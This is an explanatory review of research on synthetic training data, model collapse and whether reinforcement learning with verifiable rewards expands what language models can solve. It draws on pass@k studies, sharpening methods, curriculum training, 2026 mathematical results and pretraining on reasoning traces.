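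Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as showing that ChatGPT produced a thousandth of all the words humanity produced each day. OpenAI's reported output that year comes to about 46 trillion tokens, or 9% to 25% of the text Villalobos and colleagues estimate people uploaded. OpenAI's share of text on the public web was probably much smaller because most chatbot answers stay in private conversations, but these figures leave out every other company's models.

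The amount of synthetic text in a web crawl is harder to measure, because few pages are labelled as human-written or machine-written. *SynthSentry* (2026), which tries to detect synthetic text in training data, points out that earlier studies of model collapse describe how it develops but give no way to test an unlabelled corpus.

Shumailov and colleagues predicted that companies that had crawled the web before language models became common would have an advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold such data. An old crawl preserves older knowledge but contains nothing about later events. To cover those, developers need new human writing, which becomes harder to collect as the amount of machine text grows.

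No AI system in active use has suffered model collapse, according to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*. This makes a sudden breakdown less worrying, but it is weak evidence against a slow loss of rare knowledge, which users might not notice.

### What a student inherits

A student model can pick up its generator's faults in a single round of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that small models distilled from larger ones tend to make things up and often lack rare knowledge. Rewriting can reinforce a mistake if the generator makes it consistently. If four human pages give the right date for a battle and a generator writes twelve documents with the wrong one, the student will see the wrong date three times as often as the right one.

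Training on model output can also strengthen a model's habits. Suppose a model uses one of two equally good phrases 60% of the time, and each new model learns only from a sample of the last one's output. According to Jangjoo and colleagues' analysis, the models will eventually use only one phrase, with a 60% chance that it is the original favourite. The same process could turn a mild stereotype into a fixed one. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studies how social biases change under repeated training, cites earlier evidence that synthetic text reduces the variety of vocabulary, grammar and meaning from one generation to the next.

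*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model of simple neural networks, each trained on data generated by the one before. The model predicts that the networks can settle on a stable, well-organised dataset. But a process that favours regular patterns may still remove true exceptions.

Using several generators should help, because their errors and habits differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that models become more fragile when their synthetic text comes from only a few sources, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for keeping a variety of models in use. The benefit will be smaller if those models have trained on much the same text or on each other's output. A loss of variety is also harder to catch than a factual error. A developer can find errors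 by comparing a rewrite with its source, but documents that are each accurate and well written can together cover far less than the human text they replace.

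## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

Training on checked attempts can also narrow a model's output, because it favours the kinds of answer that a verifier has already accepted. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds anything besides reliability. If it only makes a model give more often the answers it could already give occasionally, the base model limits which answers a developer can collect, and a shortage of human text would limit them too. If it adds abilities, each round of training can help the model solve new problems, and the supply of checked answers can keep growing.

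### Counting attempts

Most studies of this question use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. About 63% of batches of 1,000 attempts will contain at least one success. If it instead succeeds once in a billion attempts, a batch of 1,000 has only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a success, and it would take about 693 million attempts to have an even chance of seeing one.

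Both solutions are in the model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model normally gives every token some probability at every step, so its support includes every text short enough for it to write. Even a very weak model's support includes correct proofs of theorems nobody has proved yet, among an enormous number of wrong ones. Reinforcement learning therefore cannot take a model outside its base model's support, but this rules out almost nothing, so a useful limit has to refer to a number of attempts that somebody could make.

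Even if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, a researcher can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about one in 2,700.

Researchers average pass@k over many problems, and the average can rise for small k while falling for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. It scores 5% on one attempt, but with 256 attempts it would almost certainly solve all ten. If training raises the success rate to 90% on eight problems and cuts it to zero on the other two, the score on one attempt rises to 72%, while the score with 256 attempts falls to 80%.

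### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, and allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some and 1,024 on others. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

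A model can reach a correct numerical answer through bad reasoning, especially in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one solution that was valid throughout. Guessing is much less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

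The trained models solved few problems that the base models missed. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could predict the trained model's solutions about as well as its own most typical ones, though they tested this on only two problems.

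More training widened the gap. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 821 competition problems kept out of training. Training used GRPO, a common form of RLVR.

| Training steps | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last 300 training steps raised the score by 3 points with one attempt but lowered it by more than 4 points with 256. The evidence for a loss at the earlier stage is weak. With 256 attempts, models trained with three of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues tried scored slightly higher than the base model on these problems. Models trained with all six scored higher than it on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems.

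The study used fairly short training runs on existing problem sets, and the starting models for programming had already had some post-training. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of feedback might produce different results.

### Sharpening

One explanation for these results is sharpening, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines as any process that shifts a model towards the responses in which it already has the most confidence. This can improve a model if its high-confidence responses tend to be better, since finding the best complete answer among countless possible ones takes a lot of computation.

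In reinforcement learning, the verifier decides which answers to favour. Wu and colleagues derive what happens if training moves the model no further from its base than it must to reach a given success rate. Training then multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same amount. Let c be the base model's chance of answering correctly, and let m be the factor by which training raises correct answers relative to wrong ones. The new chance is

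mc / (1 − c + mc)

With m = 1,000, a success rate of one in 1,000 attempts rises to one in two, while a rate of one in a billion rises only to one in a million, which is still too rare to see. A strategy that accounted for 1% of the base model's correct answers still accounts for 1% of correct answers after training.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested how much sharpening can achieve without a verifier or any training. Their program has the base model write part of an answer, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then compares the two versions, strongly favouring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After many comparisons, the program produces each complete answer with a probability roughly proportional to the fourth power of its probability under the base model.

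Sharpening complete answers has a different effect from sharpening each token, which is simpler. Suppose a model can give three answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the two 30% answers begin with the same word. Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the 40% answer's share to 61%. Doing the same one word at a time reduces it to 16%, because the word that begins the other two answers has a combined probability of 60%.

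The table shows single-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests advanced science.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening complete answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening complete answers took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation, but it produced 87% of GRPO's improvement on MATH500. Unlike GRPO, it also preserved the base model's advantage when given many attempts. For this model and these problems, most of reinforcement learning's improvement was available in the base model's own probabilities.

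The same method did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. It did not meaningfully improve on choosing the most probable token each time, and more of the long answers ended in repetition or without a conclusion. On MATH500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models. This differs from Karan and Du's figure partly because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a base model whose tokens were already moderately sharpened. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise found that sharpening complete answers beat sharpening tokens only when the base model already suited the task reasonably well.

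Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices responsible for the trained model's gain. They let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain alone. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, made it perform worse. The trained model had learned where a different choice would help, and simply preferring more probable answers did not give the base model that knowledge.

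This result does not show that training created solutions the base model could never find. With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems. The combined model solved 67.5%, but its lead over the base model was within the margin of error.

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning and, every ten steps, discarded all but the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. Test accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary training. They interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning mainly makes sampling more efficient, but a simple change to a model's weights can still have a large effect on what it can do.

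### How training loses solutions

Exact sharpening with a verifier multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor above one. This cannot lower pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, for any k. Exact sharpening therefore cannot explain why trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts, so the losses must come from how training works in practice.

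Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces these losses to the small number of attempts per problem in each training step, typically eight. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct solution, and the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and makes the model more confident in its usual approach, which fails on this problem. The correct solution can become much rarer before it appears in a group.

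If this account is right, losses should be concentrated among problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Zhou's remedy is to have the base model attempt each problem eight times first. If every attempt fails, training on that problem ignores the reward and uses a penalty to keep the model's output close to the base model's. Zhou reports that this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts to 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for standard training.

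Those results need independent confirmation. Zhou presents the scores as new measurements, but the scores for the base model and one GRPO run match, to the decimal, figures that Yue and colleagues had already published. The paper also reports about 200 lost problems overall but about 650 among the rarely solved ones, which the overall count should include. The argument about small groups does not depend on these figures, and other studies have measured the loss of solvable problems. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

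This kind of loss also affects the synthetic data a developer collects. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 answers from the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings, while 16 from the trained model had 3.2. A developer who kept only the trained model's answers would get more correct solutions but fewer approaches to each problem.

### Longer training

The opposing view is that most experiments stop too early to show new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. Among other measures to keep it exploring, they periodically reset the reference model, which limits how far training can change the model.

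Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later tested two versions of the model with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The table shows four kinds of puzzle on which the results of the comparison differed.

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of 20 points | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 1 | 0% | 18% |
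| | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Planning how to move boxes | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

ProRL usually solved the network puzzle in one attempt, while the starting model needed thousands to approach that success rate. By the standard of support, this is not a new ability, but anyone using the model would consider it one. On the box-moving puzzle, ProRL was still well ahead after 16,384 attempts, which is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can add abilities that more sampling would not easily match.

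Across all the tests, however, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that the starting model missed and missed 175 that the starting model solved. Only 9 of the 48 were mathematics problems. Some of these differences would occur by chance. If two identical models each had an even chance of solving a problem within the allowed attempts, a quarter of such problems would be gains (solved only by the second model) and a quarter would be losses (solved only by the first). Chance alone would make gains and losses about equal, so it does not explain why losses were more than three times as common.

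The starting model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The comparison therefore shows what reinforcement learning added after distillation, which may differ from what it would add to a model trained only on human text.

A smaller experiment also suggests that the length of training matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so the problems were not near its limit. Short training mostly taught the model to format its answers consistently, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

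### Help with problems the model always fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add a few worked solutions so that a model can learn from problems it always fails. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. They give the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sort the problems by how soon it succeeds.
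2. They choose 10 problems that it rarely solves and 10 that it does not solve, and train it on a teacher's solutions to them.
3. They apply GRPO to a range of problems suited to the model's current level.

After three rounds of curriculum training, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solved an average of 9.8 percentage points more of the test problems within 256 attempts than their base models did. Standard training lowered the average share solved by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately, and the curriculum models solved 226 of them. The published totals imply that the curriculum models failed to solve only 38 problems that the base models had solved.

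Reinforcement learning was not solely responsible for this. Each model also learned from about 60 solutions written by a teacher, and the main comparison includes no model trained on those solutions alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can expand the range of problems a model can solve. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset in two ways. Imitating worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four.

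Some of the base scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues started with several models, including an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model that scored 0% on one attempt at the 2024 AIME problems. Wu and colleagues measured 31% for a DeepSeek model with less than a fifth as many parameters, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The larger model's answers were probably cut off or not recognised by the grader. For some of the 226 newly solved problems, training may therefore only have helped the models finish within the token limit or use the right format.

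The result for Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 73.6% of MATH500, the version with standard training solved 55.4%, and the curriculum version solved 88.0%. A small amount of well-chosen outside help seems able to reverse the loss that standard training usually causes, at least for some models.

### Comparing the experiments

The table shows how the results depend on what training supplied.

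| Study | What training supplied | Attempts per problem | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 450 steps | Verdicts on final answers | 256 | 69.1% to 63.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Verdicts on final answers | 256 | 61.6% to 61.4% |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL | Verdicts on a wide range of tasks, over a long run | 1,024 to 16,384 | 48 gained, 175 lost |
| Cai and colleagues | Verdicts and about 60 worked solutions per model | 256 | 226 gained, 38 lost |

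Together, these studies provide good evidence that standard reinforcement learning on small models mostly makes existing successes more reliable, while making some rare ones less likely. They provide weaker evidence of a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can add, because each used a finite number of attempts and none trained a model near frontier scale. The mixed results from ProRL also suggest that the answer depends on the task.

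The tests may also underestimate how well sharpening can build new abilities. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, so no feasible pass@k test would detect the ability. But the model could practise each step on easier problems, where one success in ten attempts is enough to learn from. If this sharpening raised the success rate to 90% per step, the model would solve the ten-step problem in about 35% of attempts, which would be a new ability for all practical purposes.

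This works only if the base model already has some chance of getting each step right. In the controlled experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to choose well among strategies they had learned in earlier training, but progress stalled when the better strategy was not among them.

### New mathematics in 2026

Frontier models have since solved problems that no person had solved, so their training text cannot have contained the solutions.

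FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics, is the most direct measure of progress. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest level, and solved the last problem in it that no model had solved before. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models. The people who set the problems already know the answers, so a high score shows ability on unfamiliar problems, not the discovery of new mathematics.

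In the following months, models made new discoveries. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean in mathematics.

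A day earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) had refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science. The first was that the time needed to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM) must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. The second was that the time needed to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP) must grow as the cube of the number of points. The new algorithms lower these exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

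In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

These results refute the strict claim that a language model can only restate what people have already written. The 3SUM case is especially clear, because researchers had built many other results on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. A model that only reflected the prevailing opinion in its training text would have repeated that assumption. The results are consistent with the data processing inequality, because the proofs follow from axioms and definitions that people had already written down.

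The narrower claim about reinforcement learning is harder to settle, because we can't tell from a proof how often the base model would have found it. However, if a base model with a trillion parameters had a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem, and each attempt took 100,000 tokens, a billion attempts at that one problem would use 100 trillion tokens and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about a fifth of the compute reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could not plausibly have solved hundreds of problems that way, so something must have made success far more likely than one in a billion.

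Pretraining could have provided the ability, since a larger base model trained on more of the mathematical literature may already solve problems that smaller ones never do. Reinforcement learning could have raised the odds of success further by teaching the model which steps to try and when to check its work. Search while the model is working could also have contributed, since a system can explore many approaches, discard those that fail and build on partial results. Using a single prompt for each problem limits human guidance, but it does not show how many attempts the system made.

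The effect of synthetic data is even harder to isolate, because it enters training through reinforcement learning and may also enter through rewritten or generated text in pretraining. A developer would have to give the base model and the trained model the same unsolved problems, tools and amount of compute. A large advantage for the trained model would show what reinforcement learning contributed. To measure what synthetic text added in pretraining, the developer would also have to test a second base model, pretrained without synthetic text but otherwise identical to the first.

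## How training on synthetic data changes what a model can learn next

Synthetic data can also help a model indirectly, by changing how much it learns from later training. Two base models may do equally badly at a task, yet reinforcement learning may improve one of them twice as much as the other. If synthetic text can give a model whatever causes the larger improvement, the text is more useful than its immediate effect on test scores suggests.

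### The bootstrapping problem

A model learns nothing from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on tasks it always fails. If it solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 128 attempts has about a 1.3% chance of containing a success. If training on a few synthetic worked examples raises the success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 99.9%. A small amount of synthetic text can therefore determine whether a long and expensive training run works.

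### Priming a model with useful habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues investigated why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They trained two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

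About 30 steps into training, Qwen had begun to write much longer answers, in which it checked its results and abandoned approaches that were not working. Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviors that already appear in some successful attempts, so Gandhi and colleagues tried teaching Llama these behaviors first. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed various combinations of four behaviors: checking results, backtracking from dead ends, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. For each combination, they trained the models on 1,000 solutions before starting reinforcement learning.

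After priming with all four habits, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. It did just as well when every solution in the priming set was wrong, as long as the solutions showed the right habits, so the benefit did not come from correct answers. Longer answers alone did not help either, since Llama's final score stayed at 30% to 35% after priming with placeholder text of the same length.

Reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards became less common. A developer may therefore not need to know in advance which habits a task requires, as long as the examples cover several.

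These priming examples came from the same game as the test. To get more general examples, Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare even there. They selected documents that showed these habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. A control set, rewritten in the same format from documents without the habits, produced little improvement. The researchers instructed the larger Qwen model to include the habits only in the first set, so it may have added some that were not in the original documents.

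### Worked examples during reinforcement learning

A developer can put worked examples in a model's prompts during reinforcement learning and gradually remove them, instead of priming the model beforehand. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) began by adding two solved examples to half of the training problems. They steadily reduced that share to zero, so the model had to solve problems without examples by the end.

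They tested the method on Q, a programming language for financial databases that is scarce in public code. Their starting model had 7 billion parameters and extra pretraining on Q, but it solved none of the test problems. Showing it examples without further training raised the success rate to only 0.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning still made some progress, because the grader gave partial credit for each test a program passed.

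| Training | Valid Q code | Tests passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

The model solved five times as many problems with examples as without them, even though slightly less of its code was valid. Without examples, it mostly learned to write valid code.

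The method was less reliable on puzzles. With GRPO, it improved two 3-billion-parameter models' scores on all five kinds of puzzle, by between 1.3 and 22.3 percentage points. With another algorithm, RLOO, it greatly improved scores on three kinds but lowered them on the other two, including matrix puzzles, where the score fell from 8.7% to 1.7%. Starting with examples in more than half of the prompts also worsened results on the one puzzle tested. Agashe and colleagues attribute this to the examples reducing the model's own exploration.

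An earlier model can guide training in place of written examples. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a developer trains a base model by reinforcement learning, then starts again from the same base with the trained model as a guide. In one of every 16 attempts, the guide replaces tokens that the new model favours much more strongly than the guide does. The guidance stops after 60 steps because longer guidance could restrict exploration. The new run learned faster and scored higher than one without a guide, but the method requires a complete earlier run.

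### How the stages of training interact

Researchers rarely know what an ordinary model learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models entirely on computer-generated arithmetic problems. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

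On problems of the length covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning made success more reliable but did not increase the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128). On longer problems, it raised that share by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on much harder problems did not produce such gains. This may explain some of the disagreement among pass@k studies, since many of them test models on subjects that pretraining already covers well.

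In another experiment, the models saw problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, during pretraining, but only two-operation problems in a second setting, such as a school. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on both settings. The models did not learn to solve longer problems in the second setting when it made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but when it made up 1%, they learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations.

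The experiment does not show whether the synthetic data's share of the corpus or its absolute amount matters. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, 1% is 300 billion, far more than people have written on most specialised subjects. The Countdown results suggest that much less is enough if it comes late in training, since 8.3 million tokens changed how a fully pretrained Llama responded to reinforcement learning. If so, a developer could use synthetic text to introduce subjects on which human text is scarce, then build on them with reinforcement learning.

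Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and midtraining, the stage before it. Using both beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving reinforcement learning 20% of the compute produced the best results on single attempts at problems slightly beyond those in pretraining, while giving it 80% worked better on the hardest problems. The models were tiny and trained only on arithmetic, so these proportions are unlikely to carry over exactly to a language model, which can apply patterns learned in one subject to another.

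### What a post-trained model can write

A base model imitates documents, and most documents present a finished result. A published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, and a software repository contains little of what the programmer tried and discarded. After reinforcement learning, a model writes out much of this work in a reasoning trace, the text it produces before its answer. It tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. If it has tools, it may also run a program and respond to the error message. That message comes from the computer, so it can add information that the model lacked.

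These traces can be very long. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its first reasoning model, reports that the length limit for each attempt rose during training from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, about the length of a novel. In *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), who leads pretraining at the AI company Arcee, argues that developers should introduce such traces before reinforcement learning because ordinary web text contains little like them.

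A developer can train a new base model on these traces to pass on what an older model learned. Whenever Microsoft AI had a better base model, it trained that model on attempts collected from earlier reinforcement learning, then resumed reinforcement learning from there. About a million traces were enough to match the earlier model's performance. Including traces that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as using only successful ones, which is consistent with the Countdown result.

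### Reasoning traces in pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether introducing reasoning data from the start of training helps. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One trained only on a general corpus, and for the other three, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens. One of these three used a large, varied collection of uneven quality, another used a small set of detailed traces written by strong models, and the third used both. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on question-and-answer examples and applied reinforcement learning to two of them.

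The table shows average scores for models fine-tuned on the small, high-quality set. Each stage uses different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| None, but twice as much fine-tuning | – | 34.0% | – |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0% | 37.3% | – |
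| Large, varied collection | 64.1% | 46.7% | – |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

On the 2024 AIME problems, the final scores were 45.2% with reasoning data in pretraining and 12.3% without it. Adding the high-quality set to the large collection made no difference immediately after pretraining but raised scores by about four points after fine-tuning, so a developer who evaluated only the base models would have missed the benefit.

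Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores, because the experiment does not separate the effect of training on reasoning data earlier from the effect of training on more of it. The three models pretrained with reasoning data received about 200 billion tokens of it, and doubling the baseline's fine-tuning probably still left it with far less.

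Apart from its narrower range of subjects, the small set had the disadvantage of repetition. Its 1.2 million examples would have to average 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repeating, so the model must have seen them many times. The large collection had enough text to avoid this. Stronger models had also written the high-quality traces, so some of the gain was distillation.

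### Lost variety and forgetting

Training on a model's successful attempts makes those attempts more likely and others less likely. Developers track this through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Microsoft AI aimed to keep entropy at 0.3 during reinforcement learning, equivalent to choosing among about 1.35 equally likely tokens at each step. If entropy falls too far, a model's attempts at a problem become nearly identical and tend to all succeed or all fail, in which case the model learns nothing from comparing them. Even before entropy gets that low, a working but rarely used approach may stop appearing in groups of attempts, as in Zhou's account of how training loses solutions.

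Microsoft AI countered the loss of variety by adjusting how strongly each update could favour a token. GRPO normally stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by a set factor. When entropy fell below the target, Microsoft AI's training program raised that limit from 2.5 times the old probability to as much as 5 times, so that unusual tokens in successful attempts could become common more quickly. It lowered the limit again when entropy rose above the target, because too high a limit could make the model's output increasingly random.

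Training on traces from an earlier run can also make a model's outputs less varied. Microsoft AI found that using far more than a million traces brought little benefit and risked leaving too little variety for later reinforcement learning. Traces from several strong versions of the model worked better than traces from the final version alone. For the same number of tokens, adding new problems helped more than adding attempts at old ones. These measures resemble the precautions against model collapse, but they are meant to preserve the model's ability to explore.

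Newly learned behaviour can also displace older skills. When Microsoft AI trained on traces from runs with shorter length limits, the model could lose some of its ability to handle long documents, so the company mixed in data from midtraining. Akter and colleagues found a trade-off between mathematics and following instructions. Models fine-tuned on the high-quality traces averaged 58.7% in mathematics and 43.6% in following instructions, while those fine-tuned on the large mixed collection averaged 30.9% and 56.4%. For one model, doubling a similar large collection lowered the mathematics score from 28.4% to 23.5%.

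The benefits of synthetic data can also fade. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested a warm-up on synthetic data, such as sequences of nested brackets, before training on human text. This warm-up helped less as the amount of human text grew. Even with only 100 million tokens of distinct human text, repeating that text worked better than any schedule that used synthetic data. Mixing in synthetic data throughout training preserved the models' performance on that data but did not significantly improve their predictions of human text.

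### The 2026 disagreement over the starting point

Developers disagree about whether to prepare a model for reinforcement learning with human text alone. Microsoft AI pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens of human text, tried to remove machine-written pages and used no synthetic data. The company argues that abilities copied from another model are less robust and harder to steer, which makes them a poor foundation for long reinforcement learning. Its first reinforcement learning run started from a model that had not been deliberately trained on reasoning traces and was only prompted to reason before answering. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME.

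A strong enough base model can therefore overcome the bootstrapping problem without worked examples, at least in mathematics. This does not mean that human text gives better results. The newsletter writer kenhuangus considers the company's argument about robustness plausible but unproven, because the report includes few measurements of the benefit.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model whose 20 trillion pretraining tokens included synthetic questions, answers and explanations. In an experiment on a related base model, adding some of this material during 100 billion tokens of further pretraining raised accuracy on the science test GPQA from 30.8% to 41.9%, but raised average accuracy in mathematics only from 87.6% to 87.9%. NVIDIA based the new questions on the training sections of public question sets, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with that style of question.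 The experiment measured accuracy before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the model could learn from reinforcement learning.

Singh favours synthetic data but considers the question unsettled. Both companies have moved away from general web pages, which made up about 85% of GPT-3's training mixture and 15% of Microsoft's. Part of that drop occurs because Microsoft counts mathematical and scientific pages separately, but code now makes up 55% of its mixture. The companies differ less over synthetic data than their pretraining policies suggest, because Microsoft does train new models on machine-written reasoning, but only after pretraining and only when its own models wrote it.

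Singh gives another reason to introduce such data early. In a mixture-of-experts model, the subnetworks specialise during pretraining, and a new kind of text can overload some of them while leaving others idle. Microsoft AI had to encourage an even spread of work across the subnetworks a thousand times more strongly when training on traces than during reinforcement learning. A model that had seen traces from the beginning might need less of this correction.

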